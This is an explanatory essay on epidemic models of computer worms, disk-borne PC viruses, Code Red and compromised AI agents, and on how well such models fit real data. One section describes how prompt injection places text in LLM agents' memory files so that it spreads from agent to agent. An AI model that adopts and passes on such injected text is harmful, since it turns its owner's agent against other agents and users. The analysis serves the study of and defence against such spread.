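# Epidemic models of computer worms and compromised AI agents: where they fit the data and where they mislead

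## Epidemic models and the data they are fitted to

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another over a network. A computer virus travels on files or disks that people share, and a botnet is a group of infected machines under a common controller. All of them spread somewhat like an infectious disease, because each new victim can infect others. Researchers at IBM began applying the mathematics of epidemics to computer viruses in 1991. Others have since used the same equations for internet worms, botnets and, most recently, malicious text that passes between AI agents.

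Most of these models are compartmental, meaning they sort a population into a few states, such as susceptible (able to catch the infection), infected and recovered, and give the rates at which members move between them. They ignore everything else about the members. This simplicity makes them attractive, since two or three numbers can generate the curve of a whole outbreak, but it also means that a close fit to the data may establish much less than it appears to.

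### Three models

The simplest model has two states. A susceptible host can become infected, and an infected host stays infected for good, hence the name SI. Let a be the share of vulnerable machines already infected. Let K be the growth rate, meaning the number of new infections that one infected host causes per unit time at the start, when almost every other host is susceptible. Later, some of its attempts land on machines that already carry the infection, and those attempts achieve nothing. Only the share 1 − a is still open, so each infected host now causes K(1 − a) new infections per unit time. Multiplying by the share of hosts doing the infecting gives

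da/dt = K a (1 − a)

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, derived the equation in this way for scanning worms, which spread by trying network addresses, often random ones, and infecting the vulnerable machines that answer. To solve it, divide both sides by a(1 − a) and integrate. The result is ln(a/(1 − a)) = K(t − T), where T is a constant of integration, and rearranging yields the logistic curve:

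a = e^(K(t−T)) / (1 + e^(K(t−T)))

At t = T, half the vulnerable machines are infected. The curve is nearly exponential long before T, when the denominator is close to 1, and flattens out just below 1 long after T. Traffic from the Code Red worm rose along such a curve in July 2001. The number of vulnerable machines, N, does not appear in the formula, and Staniford and colleagues point out that the speed of the takeover depends only on K.

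In practice people clean their machines. If a cleaned machine is as vulnerable as before, the model is SIS: susceptible, infected, susceptible again. Write i for the infected share, β for the infection rate and γ for the recovery rate, so that an infection lasts 1/γ on average:

di/dt = β i (1 − i) − γ i

The first term is the SI equation again, with β in the place of K. The second counts recoveries. While i is tiny the equation reduces to di/dt ≈ (β − γ) i, so the infection grows only if β exceeds γ. Epidemiologists usually put the same condition in terms of R0, the average number of others that one infected host infects in a fully susceptible population. A host that causes β infections per unit time for a period of 1/γ causes β/γ in all, so R0 = β/γ and the threshold is R0 = 1. Below it, infected hosts fail to replace themselves and the outbreak dies out. Above it, the infection climbs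 until new infections balance recoveries. Setting di/dt to zero and dividing by i gives β(1 − i) = γ, and therefore

i = 1 − γ/β = 1 − 1/R0

The endemic level is the share of machines that remain infected in the long run. Suppose owners clean a tenth of the infected machines each day (γ = 0.1). If the infection rate β is 0.5 per day, R0 is 5 and 80% of machines are infected at any time. If β is 0.11, R0 is 1.1 and the endemic level is 9%. Near the threshold of R0 = 1, small changes in either rate cause large changes in the endemic level.

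In the SIR model, recovery brings lasting immunity, or removes the host altogether. Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, write it with s, i and r for the susceptible, infected and removed shares:

ds/dt = −β i s

di/dt = β i s − γ i

dr/dt = γ i

The threshold is again R0 = β/γ = 1, as *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) shows for both models, but outbreaks above it develop differently. Infection uses up susceptible hosts, and nothing replenishes them. Once their share s falls below 1/R0, the number of infected hosts starts to shrink, and the outbreak ends with some hosts never infected. If it began with very few infections, the share of hosts ever infected, r, solves r = 1 − e^(−R0 r), which gives about 58% for an R0 of 1.5 and 94% for an R0 of 3.

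If a host meets c others per unit time and each meeting transmits the infection with probability q, the infection rate is β = cq. A worm that scans at random picks from the 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) possible addresses in IPv4, the older and still common version of internet addressing. If N machines are vulnerable, each try finds one with probability N/2^32. If each infected machine tries r addresses per unit time, then β = rN/2^32, so a scanning worm spreads faster when more machines are vulnerable.

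### What the equations take for granted

Each of these models rests on the same handful of simplifications:

- Homogeneous mixing: every infected host is equally likely to contact every other. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* equates this with a contact rate that is constant and independent of any differences within the system. Random scanning comes close. A virus that mails itself to the people in an address book does not.
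- A constant infection rate. For Staniford and colleagues K is one number for the whole internet, whatever a machine's processor, connection or location. It also stays the same over time, even if worm traffic begins to choke the network.
- A fixed and known population. Their model leaves out patching during the outbreak, machines that people switch off at night and any spread behind firewalls.
- Independent infections, numerous enough for luck to average out.
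- Either lasting immunity (SIR) or none at all (SIS).

In *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002) raised an early objection to the immunity assumption. They argued that SIS describes a single worm poorly because whoever cleans a machine will probably patch it too. SIR is not right either, because it removes only infected hosts, whereas administrators also patch machines the worm has not reached.

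Chance affects an outbreak most at the start, when few machines are infected. Rohloff and Başar, in *Deterministic and Stochastic Models for the Detection of Random Constant Scanning Worms*, simulated a worm with 350,000 potential victims as a random process. When they started from one infected machine, the runs traced nearly the same curve, but some ran hours ahead of others. When they started with half the machines infected, the runs were practically identical. Zou, Gao and colleagues (2003), in *Monitoring and Early Warning for Internet Worms*, started from ten infected machines out of 360,000, and across 100 runs the worm took between 200 and 258 minutes to reach 2% of the population. In a large outbreak, chance therefore mostly shifts T without changing the curve's shape. In a network of a few dozen hosts, random differences don't average out, so a smooth equation can only describe the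 mean outcome.

### How the data arise

Security researchers rarely observe infections directly. They track scanning worms mainly with network telescopes, which are blocks of internet addresses that no real machine uses. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact these addresses, so much of the traffic they receive is scanning. The rest includes stray packets from misconfigured machines and side effects of other attacks.

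Smaller telescopes miss more. Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2004), in *Network Telescopes*, calculated that if an infected machine tries ten random addresses a second, a telescope covering 1/256 of all addresses receives its first packet from that machine after 25.6 seconds on average. The average wait is 1.8 hours for a telescope with 65,536 addresses and 19 days for one with 256. Because a small telescope detects each infection late, its count of infected machines lags behind the true number and loses its logistic shape. On clean simulated data, a fit to these host counts still worked for telescopes down to about 33,000 addresses. The group's first attempts to fit host counts from real worms went much worse.

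Counting scans instead of hosts avoids the lag, because all the infected machines contribute to the traffic at once. But Moore and colleagues show that the expected number of scans depends on the scan rate r and the population N only through their product, so a worm with a tenth of the victims, each scanning ten times as fast, would produce the same traffic at the telescope from the first hour to the plateau. Without the worm's code, a telescope operator also cannot distinguish slow scanning of a narrow range of addresses from fast scanning of the whole internet. Running totals of infected addresses do not show repairs, and they count a machine twice if its provider gives it a new address.

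Telescopes are also shrinking as IPv4 addresses grow scarce. *Through a Smaller Lens*, by Degen, Kempen and colleagues, reports that two major telescopes lost 34% and 96% of their address space within ten years. In hour-long samples from April 2025, 37% of observed sources reached a block of 65,536 addresses in each of three telescopes. Much of the scanning was therefore indiscriminate, but at least one of the three blocks missed the other 63% of sources. An infection that travels by disk, e-mail or shared file can also spread without sending any traffic to a telescope.

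When better data are unavailable, researchers use incident reports and antivirus records. Organisations file incident reports only for infections they notice and choose to disclose, so infections that administrators clean up without reporting are not counted. The date on a report is usually the date of discovery. Antivirus records cover only one vendor's customers, who are probably better protected than other people. These records begin once the vendor's software can recognise the malware, and an entry may represent a blocked attempt rather than an infection. Pooling data from many contributors broadens coverage but does not produce a random sample. By 2003, according to Zou and colleagues, the SANS Institute's Internet Storm Center was gathering over three million log entries a day, all from participants who had installed intrusion sensors.

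Human epidemiology has the same difficulty, and Melikechi and colleagues describe it in terms that also apply to worms and compromised agents. The cases reported on a given day are a fraction p of past infections, spread out by the delay between infection and report. If p is constant, the reports keep much of the shape of the infection curve. If p rises because people have heard of the outbreak and started looking for cases, reports grow faster than infections, and a modeller who doesn't correct for this will overestimate the outbreak's growth.

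### Three meanings of "fits"

Researchers may say that a model fits an outbreak after doing any of three things, some much harder than others.

The easiest way to fit an epidemic model is to take the record of a whole outbreak and find the parameter values that bring the equation closest to it. For a logistic curve, these are K, T and the height of the plateau. Many processes start slowly, speed up and then slow down as they approach a limit, so an S-shaped match is weak evidence for any particular mechanism, and extra parameters make it weaker. In their Code Red paper, Zou and colleagues say that they selected their parameters so that the solution would match the observations, and that predicting a future worm would require some way to determine those parameters beforehand.

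Forecasting the later part of an outbreak from its early part is harder, as an example with two hypothetical worms shows. Both follow the SI model exactly, start with ten infected machines, and have K = 1 per hour, but one has 100,000 potential victims and the other has a million.

| Hours since start | Infected, if 100,000 are vulnerable | Infected, if 1,000,000 are vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
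| 2 | 74 | 74 |
| 4 | 543 | 546 |
| 6 | 3,880 | 4,020 |
| 8 | 23,000 | 28,900 |
| 10 | 68,800 | 180,500 |
| 12 | 94,200 | 619,400 |

After six hours the counts differ by less than 4%. An observer whose figures may be off by 10% could estimate K very well at that point but could not tell whether the outbreak will stop at 100,000 machines or at a million. The curves separate clearly at around eight hours, when the smaller outbreak has already reached almost a quarter of the machines it will infect.

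A parameter is identifiable if the data can determine its value. Melikechi and colleagues distinguish structural identifiability, which concerns noise-free data, from practical identifiability, which concerns the data available in practice. The population size in the table is structurally identifiable, because exact counts would tell the two worms apart from the start, but six hours of imperfect counts cannot tell them apart.

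Adding recovery to the model makes its parameters even harder to estimate. The same authors simulated an SIR epidemic with β = 0.21 and γ = 0.07, a true R0 of 3, then added noise and refitted the model 1,000 times. The estimates fell along a line on which β − γ, the early growth rate of the curve, hardly changed, while R0 ranged from 1.88 to 5.01. Those two R0 values imply that about 76% and 99% of the population, respectively, would eventually be infected. The estimates varied this much even though the data ran until more than half the population had caught the disease.

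Research on human outbreaks supports this. *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* finds that early data quickly narrow the plausible parameters to combinations that give the right initial growth rate, but that estimating each parameter separately takes far longer. *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1* describes the early growth rate as easy to estimate. Calculating R0 from the growth rate requires the generation interval, which is the time between a host's infection and the infections it causes. Estimating that interval generally requires data on individual cases.

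Some quantities cannot be estimated even from perfect data. *On parameter identifiability in network-based epidemic models* (2022) shows that in the SIR model the number of contacts, c, and the infection rate per contact, q, enter the equations only as a product. A defender who has only a population curve therefore cannot determine whether an infection spreads because hosts meet often or because they catch it easily, although the remedies are different.

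The hardest test of an epidemic model is to predict the growth rate from the mechanism before any fitting. If one infected machine is measured trying r = 12 addresses a second, and a survey finds N = 100,000 vulnerable machines, then rN/2^32 gives a growth rate K of about 1 per hour. Success at this test counts for more because the prediction can turn out to be plainly wrong. Measuring the scan rate r would also have settled the puzzle in the table, because with a million vulnerable machines the same K requires only 1.2 tries a second. Zou and colleagues build their early-warning method on this relation. They estimate the growth rate from early traffic, take the scan rate from monitors placed close to infected machines, and calculate N. This gave them far better results than estimating N from the curve alone.

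To set up their Code Red simulation, the same researchers took K = 1.8 per hour from an earlier fit and used the formula to calculate a scan rate of 358 per minute for each machine. Putting 358 back into the formula would return 1.8 whether or not the formula describes the worm correctly, so that agreement doesn't test the formula.

### What "infected" means for an AI agent

An LLM agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that acts through tools: it runs commands, opens files and web pages, and sends messages. Many agents also have persistent memory, usually files that the surrounding software loads into the model's input at the start of each session. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, describe this design in OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform with more than 40,000 active instances. The owner's instructions and a stranger's message reach the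 model as text in the same input, and either can steer what it does next. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in content that the agent will read, and the agent follows it as an instruction. If the text also ends up in a memory file and leads the agent to pass it on, it can spread. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed throughout. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) locates the change entirely in the context, the text the model is working from. Zhang and colleagues count an agent as infected if the text persists in its core configuration file, the text takes effect at every new session, and the agent passes it on with no further help from the attacker. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), where agents lose their chat context after each session, a separate language model reviews the files an agent has modified and decides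 whether the agent is infected.

The choice of definition affects the equations. According to *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, contagion among agents requires a usable communication path and harmful adoption by the recipient, which correspond to the contacts c and the adoption probability q in β = cq. Here q is the chance that an agent exposed to the content takes it up. An agent that obeys an injected instruction once and keeps no trace of it might count towards q under a loose definition, but not under the three conditions. Recovery is equally hard to define, because resetting the session clears the context but leaves the memory files unchanged. None of the three models has a compartment for files, although a shared file can keep infecting its readers after its author has stopped accessing it, as happens in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026).

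## Disk-borne PC viruses, 1988–2000

Before most PCs had a network connection, viruses spread between them mainly on floppy disks. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) describes two main kinds. A boot virus occupies the part of a disk that a computer reads first at startup. Starting a PC from an infected floppy copies the virus to the hard disk, and the PC then typically infects every writable floppy put into it. A file virus attaches itself to a program. When someone runs that program, the virus stays in memory and infects other programs as they start. People then pass on the infected programs by disk or through a shared server.

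These viruses spread only when someone passed on a disk or program, and people mostly swapped these with those around them. White (1998), in *Open Problems in Computer Virus Research*, gives the example of an office in Paris whose staff constantly reinfect each other's machines but never exchange a document with anyone in New Zealand.

### A threshold on a directed graph

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM published an SIS model of computer viruses in 1991. They represented the PCs as points in a directed graph, where an arrow from one PC to another means that the first can infect the second. The arrows have a direction because some people hand out disks without accepting any. An infected PC transmits the virus along each of its arrows at a rate q, and its owner finds and removes the virus at a rate γ. *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks*, by Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, gives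 the result as the ordinary SIS equation with β = cq, where c is the average number of arrows leaving a PC and q is now a rate per arrow instead of a probability per meeting.

The virus can therefore spread only if q/γ exceeds 1/c. The model starts from a graph, but the equation includes only the average number of arrows, not which PCs they connect. For this reason, Chakrabarti and colleagues consider it a good approximation only where contacts are fairly homogeneous.

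A virus above the threshold can still die out by chance if the first few owners clean their machines quickly. White explains that in the simplest version of the model, a virus that starts on one PC becomes widespread with probability 1 − γ/β, which is also the formula for the endemic level. A virus that spreads five times as fast as people remove it should take hold 80% of the time and then infect 80% of all PCs.

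### IBM's incident records

The IBM group followed a fixed population of several hundred thousand PCs for six years to find out how common viruses were. The population was international but weighted towards the United States. The PCs resembled those of other very large companies, except that their users ran antivirus software regularly, knew what a virus was, and reported infections to a central office. For each incident the group recorded the date, the place, the virus, and how many PCs and disks it had infected.

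Kephart and White (1992), in *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?*, define an incident as one entry of a virus from outside an organisation, together with all the infections that follow from it. This let them separate the size of an incident, which depends on how well the virus spreads inside the organisation, from the number of incidents, which depends on how often viruses arrive. If the organisation's defences at the boundary stay the same, the number of incidents should rise and fall with the prevalence of viruses in the outside world.

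While the companies were still introducing their antivirus measures, the average incident involved 3.4 PCs. In 1991, with the measures in place, the average was 1.6, and 80% of incidents involved one PC or none. Kephart and White concluded that viruses were below the epidemic threshold inside this population but kept arriving from outside, where some were above it. A rough calculation is consistent with this. If every incident began with one infected PC, and each infected PC infected R others on average, the mean size would be 1/(1 − R), which gives an R of about 0.7 for the earlier period and 0.4 for 1991. The true values were probably somewhat higher, because the averages include incidents in which someone found an infected disk before it infected any PC.

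Few known viruses ever appeared in reported incidents. In 1990 and 1991, IBM's group had seen between 15% and 20% of the viruses in its collection in incidents, most of them only once or twice. Ten viruses caused 69% of the incidents in 1991. By 1995 the collection contained thousands of viruses, and the share seen in incidents had fallen below 10%. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (Kephart and White, 1993) attributes the rarity of most viruses partly to the epidemic threshold, since many of them spread too slowly to replace themselves.

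The total number of incidents grew much more slowly than some people had forecast. Peter Tippett, another virus researcher, had predicted exponential growth until a virus reached about 20% of all computers. IBM's counts for the first three quarters of 1990 fitted an exponential curve extremely well, with a doubling time of 4.7 months. Kephart and White extended that curve to the end of 1991, where it implied a ninefold increase, but the actual increase was 2.5-fold. A curve fitted to the 1991 data alone had a doubling time of 12 months, whereas exponential growth should have a constant doubling time. Kephart and White add that the total was the wrong quantity for an epidemic model anyway, because it also rises when people write new viruses. For most individual viruses, a straight line fitted at least as well as an exponential curve.

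The infection rate was also low. White and colleagues reported about one incident per thousand PCs per quarter in well-prepared organisations. Kephart and White calculated a similar rate from a survey by the market research firm Dataquest, with 0.82 incidents per thousand PCs for the third quarter of 1991, against 0.90 in their own IBM sample. The survey had reported the share of organisations with at least one incident, but newspapers mistook this for the share of users. Kephart and White estimated that this mistake made the problem look about a thousand times worse than it was.

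Incident counts also rise when people look harder for infections, as they did in March 1992. News reports warned that the Michelangelo virus would destroy data on possibly millions of PCs on 6 March. In the two weeks before that date, so many people checked their machines that virus reports in the IBM population rose to unprecedented levels. They found the Stoned virus about three times as often as Michelangelo. Reports then fell below their pre-scare level for a few months.

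### Local exchange and the "kill signal"

Kephart and White changed the model in two ways to account for these findings. The first change addressed the slow growth by making contacts local. In the homogeneous model, an infected PC early in an outbreak almost always meets healthy ones. If people exchange disks only within a small circle, the virus soon infects most of the circle. Most exchanges there are then between PCs that are already infected, so new infections occur mainly at the edge of the infected cluster. If PCs stood in a line and each could infect only the next one, the cluster would grow at its two ends and the number of infections would rise linearly. On a flat grid it would rise roughly as the square of time, which is still much slower than exponential growth.

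Regional differences in the IBM data also suggest that contacts were local. In 1991 the ten most common viruses caused 87% of incidents in North America but only 63% elsewhere, and the Form virus was much more common outside North America. A population that mixed evenly worldwide would have roughly the same viruses everywhere. Kephart and White could not convincingly explain the size of the difference and left it as a challenge for future modellers.

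The second change concerned the low infection rate in well-run businesses. In the basic SIS model, people discover each infection independently, but in the new version, discovering one infection triggers checks on neighbouring machines, which Kephart and White called a "kill signal". These checks work best when contacts are local, because an infected PC's neighbours are the machines most likely to have infected it or been infected by it. IBM's policy of central reporting and response worked on a similar principle, and *Computers and epidemiology* (Kephart, White and Chess, 1993) calls such a policy an extremely effective defence.

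The fall in average incident size from 3.4 to 1.6 PCs is consistent with this. But the companies introduced antivirus software, user education and central response together, and the figures compare one period with another, so the data can't isolate the effect of checking neighbours. The kill signal also doesn't explain why viruses were rare in the rest of the world, where most PCs had no central office to send one.

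By 1995 the group thought that changes in computers explained most of the worldwide trends. The Brain virus infected floppies but not hard disks, so it faded when people stopped starting their PCs from floppies. Stoned, which began on 5.25-inch disks and spread only through the first floppy drive, declined as manufacturers switched that drive to 3.5-inch disks. File viruses dropped from about half of all incidents to around a tenth after Microsoft Windows became popular. In laboratory tests, Windows often failed to start on a PC with a file virus in memory, so the owner had to remove the virus, whereas most boot viruses spread from within Windows unnoticed. In the model, Windows had sharply raised γ for file viruses but had not changed it for boot viruses.

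White and colleagues used this reasoning in 1994 to predict that boot viruses, including some that were still rare, would keep rising and that file viruses would keep falling. Both predictions came true within a year. They covered only the direction of change, and both trends had already begun, but the mechanism came from laboratory tests instead of a fit to the incident curve. Antivirus software does not explain the opposite trends well, because even old versions detected all the common viruses and should have reduced both types.

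None of this explained why the overall level was so low. If 0.1% of PCs are infected at equilibrium, the SIS formula requires β to be only 0.1% larger than γ, and the same would have to be true of virtually every successful virus. White called this too remarkable to believe and concluded that something was wrong with the model. Changes in the computing environment may have kept viruses from reaching equilibrium, but he doubted that this was enough, since it did not explain why so few viruses spread widely. He thought a better model would probably need both clustered contacts and some machines in each cluster that caught viruses more easily or kept them longer.

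### Hubs and the vanishing threshold

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001) proposed a different solution in *Epidemic Spreading in Scale-Free Networks*. They argued that the problem came from assuming that every computer has about the same number of contacts. In a scale-free network, the share of nodes with d links typically falls off as a power of d between d^−2 and d^−3, so most nodes have a few links while a few hubs have a very large number. The physical internet has roughly this structure.

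Their calculation tracks nodes with different numbers of links separately. Let i_d be the infected share of nodes with d links, and let Θ be the probability that a randomly chosen link leads to an infected node. Then

di_d/dt = q d (1 − i_d) Θ − γ i_d

At equilibrium, when few nodes are infected, i_d is approximately (q/γ) d Θ, so a node with twice as many links is twice as likely to be infected. It is also at the end of twice as many links, so it counts double in Θ. The number of links therefore enters twice, and averaging over all nodes gives a threshold of

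q/γ = ⟨d⟩ / ⟨d²⟩

where ⟨d⟩ is the average number of links and ⟨d²⟩ is the average of its square. If every node has exactly c links, this is Kephart and White's 1/c. Now take 1,000 PCs of which 990 have 4 links and ten have 400. The average is about 8 links, which would put the threshold at 1/8 in the homogeneous model. The new formula puts it near 1/200, because the ten hubs account for almost all of ⟨d²⟩. In an infinite scale-free network ⟨d²⟩ is infinite and the threshold is zero, so any virus can persist, however weakly it spreads.

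Such a virus persists at a very low level. For a standard type of scale-free network, in which each new node attaches itself to m existing ones, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani derived an endemic level of about 2e^(−γ/(mq)). With m = 3, nodes average six links. In a homogeneous network with the same average, a virus infects between 0 and 0.1% of machines only if q/γ lies between 0.1667 and 0.1668. In the scale-free network, any value below about 0.044 produces the same range. This removes the need for fine tuning, but the surviving viruses would still all have to be weak, because the formula gives 7% at q/γ = 0.1.

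Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani supported their argument with data on how long viruses survived. They took the prevalence tables that the trade journal *Virus Bulletin* published between February 1996 and March 2000, which covered 814 viruses, and considered those that both appeared and disappeared during these 50 months. Many vanished within two months. After that, the share still in circulation fell exponentially, as e^(−t/τ), with a characteristic lifetime τ of about 14 months for boot viruses and for macro viruses (which infect documents), and between six and nine months for file viruses. Antivirus companies usually sold a remedy within days or weeks of the first report, so the researchers reasoned that viruses with such long lifetimes must be well above the epidemic threshold. The homogeneous model predicts high prevalence for such viruses, but their actual prevalence was low. Simulated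 outbreaks on scale-free networks produced the same early drop and exponential tail.

### Objections and what the data could decide

Alun Lloyd and Robert May, who published their own analysis in *Science* in May 2001, agreed that hubs carry most of the transmission but disputed part of the conclusion. As Whipple (2001) reports in *Under the Microscope*, Lloyd objected that the result came from a model in which a cured machine can catch the same virus again and spread it. He also pointed out that the best-connected computers usually belong to the people best at dealing with viruses.

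The first objection does not affect the vanishing threshold. Moreno, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic outbreaks in complex heterogeneous networks*, repeated the calculation with lasting immunity, the SIR model, and obtained the same threshold, ⟨d⟩/⟨d²⟩. But outbreaks in the SIR model end, so it has no endemic level. The theory therefore depends on reinfection to explain the pattern in the data, the long persistence of viruses at low prevalence. *Virus Bulletin*'s tables cannot show whether PCs were reinfected, because they count reports and do not follow individual machines. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* defends the assumption by arguing that a computer's immunity depends on its user running the antivirus check. New PCs would also have kept up the supply of susceptible machines, so a virus could have persisted even if every cleaned PC became immune.

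Lloyd's point about well-defended hubs is more damaging. In the example of 1,000 PCs, protecting the ten hubs would leave no unprotected machine with more than four links and raise the threshold from about 1/200 to at least 1/4. Real networks are also finite, which by itself restores a threshold, though it can be very low. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani calculated in *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks* that with 10,000 nodes and an exponent of 2.5, the threshold is roughly a tenth of its value in a homogeneous network.

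The survival curves provide little evidence for hubs. Their exponential tail means that a surviving virus has the same chance of disappearing each month. An SIS infection that hovers around its endemic level in a finite population also dies out this way, with or without hubs, and so would viruses that vanished at a steady rate as people replaced their software. The early drop is weak evidence too, because most weakly infectious viruses also die out on the first few machines in the homogeneous model.

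The argument from long lifetimes is also shaky, because it compares τ with the time it took to develop a remedy rather than with 1/γ, the average time a PC stayed infected. White and colleagues believed that the Michelangelo scare had uncovered infections that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for a very long time. If unprotected PCs typically stayed infected for several months, a lifetime of 14 months is only a few rounds of infection, and a virus could last that long without being far above the threshold.

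Even the low prevalence is less certain than both sides assumed. IBM's figure of one incident per thousand PCs per quarter measures new infections in a well-protected population. If each incident involved 1.6 PCs and each PC stayed infected for a month, about 0.05% of those PCs would have been infected at any moment. The incident rate is proportional to prevalence in the outside world, but nobody had measured the constant of proportionality, so the records were much better for tracking worldwide trends than for estimating the worldwide level. Similarly, the small share of known viruses seen in incidents does not show what share failed despite having a real chance to spread, because some viruses in the collections may hardly have been released.

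The data rule out sustained exponential growth. They do not show whether local exchange or hubs slowed the spread, because infections also grew more slowly than exponentially in Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's simulations of networks with hubs. The choice of network was itself an inference. Vespignani's *The Role of Connectivity Patterns in Computer Virus Spreading* assigns viruses carried by file transfers to the internet's physical layout and worms carried by e-mail to the network of correspondents. There was some evidence that e-mail contacts were scale-free, but boot viruses travelled on floppies, and the internet's physical layout is weak evidence of who lent disks to whom.

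A record of disk exchanges could have helped settle whether hubs or local clusters sustained the viruses. With hubs, PCs that exchanged disks with many others should have been infected far more often than the rest, while with local clusters, infections should have been concentrated among neighbours, whatever their number of contacts. In 1992, Kephart and White listed the pattern and frequency of disk exchange among the things they most wanted to know, and noted that monitoring incidents could not reveal it. The question soon became less pressing with the arrival of worms that scanned random addresses, since they could reach any vulnerable machine on the internet without waiting for its owner to exchange anything.

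## Code Red, 2001

Code Red exploited a flaw in IIS, Microsoft's web server software. The security company eEye disclosed the flaw on 18 June 2001, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. The first version of the worm appeared on 12 July and did little damage. A second version began to spread at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July and infected more than 359,000 machines before it stopped at midnight. Two epidemic models fitted that day's data closely, but by the evening the worm had infected nearly all the vulnerable machines in one model and only about 60% of them in the other.

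### Random scanning and the fixed seed

Code Red ran 99 parallel threads on each infected machine to look for new victims. Each thread repeatedly picked a random internet address, tried to connect, and sent a copy of the worm if a web server answered. A server on another continent was as likely a target as one in the same building. The worm's design therefore led to almost exactly homogeneous mixing, except for machines behind firewalls.

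The website incidents.org cited Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's theory of hubs to explain the Code Red outbreak. Roessler (2001) objected in *Code Red, Virus Growth, and some misunderstandings* that the theory describes infections that pass along links between particular machines. Any vulnerable IIS server could infect any other directly, so the relevant network linked every pair of them.

The first version of the worm also scanned at random, but with a mistake. A random number generator computes a long sequence of numbers from a starting value, called the seed. The first version gave each thread the same seed on every machine, so all copies tried the same addresses in the same order. A newly infected machine started at the top of lists that the first machine had already worked through, and found nothing new. All the copies together therefore found only about K victims per hour, as many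 as one copy would have found alone. With N vulnerable machines, the SI equation becomes

da/dt = K (1 − a) / N

which is practically a straight line while a is small. Moore, Shannon and Brown, in *Code-Red*, rebuilt the generator from the worm's code and listed the addresses it would produce. The list included 23 addresses in their network telescope, the same 23 that infected machines had been probing. Ken Eichman, who monitored scans at the Chemical Abstracts Service in Ohio, recorded the slow growth. Eichman (2001), in *Re(2): Re(2): 'Code Red' does not seem to be scanning for IIS*, described it as more or less linear from 13 July until about 14:00 UTC on 19 July.

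Stuart Staniford, who ran the security company Silicon Defense, used this difference in *Code-Red* (Staniford, 2001), a message posted a few hours after the outbreak. He argued that a worm with a fixed seed could not have produced such a steep rise, and that someone must have released a corrected version that morning. Analysts later confirmed this by taking the new version apart. The curve was strong evidence about the mechanism in this case because the two versions would have produced very different curves.

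### The July fit

Eichman's monitor covered 65,536 addresses and counted the scans that arrived each hour. Staniford fitted the SI curve to these counts by hand, with a growth rate of K = 1.8 per hour, a midpoint of T = 11.9 and a maximum of 510,000 scans per hour. Staniford and colleagues published the fit the following year, calling the model "random constant spread". Their graph labels the hours as US Central time, but Eichman (2001), in *Code Red worm address generator pattern*, gives them as Eastern time, four hours behind UTC, which puts T at about 16:00 UTC. Moore and colleagues found the same midpoint when they fitted the model to their own data, with K = 1.6.

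| Hour beginning (UTC) | Scans recorded | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 13:00 | 16,819 | 2,700 |
| 14:00 | 36,589 | 16,200 |
| 15:00 | 116,083 | 84,300 |
| 16:00 | 295,348 | 277,900 |
| 17:00 | 466,542 | 448,100 |
| 18:00 | 520,973 | 498,600 |
| 19:00 | 513,513 | 508,100 |
| 20:00 | 513,894 | 509,700 |

Staniford placed the curve a little below the data because about 13,000 unrelated scans an hour were already arriving before the outbreak. Adding these back brings the curve within 2% of the counts from 16:00 UTC onwards, although it is up to 20% too low before that. This is a very good match for a model with three adjustable numbers. But the counts end at 21:00 UTC, three hours before the worm stopped.

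Staniford and colleagues fitted scan counts rather than counts of the distinct addresses sending them, to avoid the lag before a small telescope first detects each infected machine. At six scans per second from each machine, that lag would have averaged about three hours at Eichman's monitor. It matters much less when the count of addresses restarts every hour. From 15:00 to 20:00 UTC, Eichman recorded between 4.3 and 4.6 scans per source each hour, so his hourly curves for scans and sources had nearly the same shape.

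Since K = rN/2^32, we can calculate K from the scan rate r and the number of vulnerable machines N, and use it to check the fitted value. Staniford and colleagues first tested the equation by simulating an idealised worm with 300,000 vulnerable machines and a scan rate of 10 addresses a second. The simulation overlapped completely with an SI curve with K = 2.6 per hour, close to the 2.5 that the formula gives.

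The check is rougher for Code Red itself. Moore and colleagues observed about 11 probes per second from each infected machine. With 360,000 vulnerable machines, that implies a K of 3.3, about twice the fitted values of 1.6 and 1.8. The rate calculated from the worm's code is lower. According to Zou and colleagues, a connection attempt timed out after 21 seconds, so 99 threads would have tried at least 99/21 = 4.7 addresses per second, which gives a K of at least 1.4. The observed rate may be higher because it counts packets, and Windows normally resent an unanswered connection request before giving up. The fitted values lie between these two predictions, so the mechanism accounts for the speed of the outbreak to within a factor of about two.

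### CAIDA's count

The most complete record of the day came from CAIDA, an internet measurement group in San Diego whose network telescope covered 1/256 of all addresses. In *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, Moore and Shannon (2001) combined its data with records from two smaller address blocks at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and counted 359,104 hosts infected in about 13 hours. At its peak, the worm infected more than 2,000 new hosts per minute. Moore and Shannon treat the count at any moment as a lower bound because the monitors received only a sample of the scans.

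At 16:30 UTC, shortly after the midpoint of the outbreak, a campus router began to block the worm's traffic before it reached the telescope. From then on, the researchers relied on sampled traffic records from that router and on the smaller blocks, both of which detect new infections more slowly. The sampled records also have a gap from 16:51 to 17:21 UTC. The two epidemic models predict similar early growth but differ after 16:30, when some of the apparent slowdown may have come from the change in data sources.

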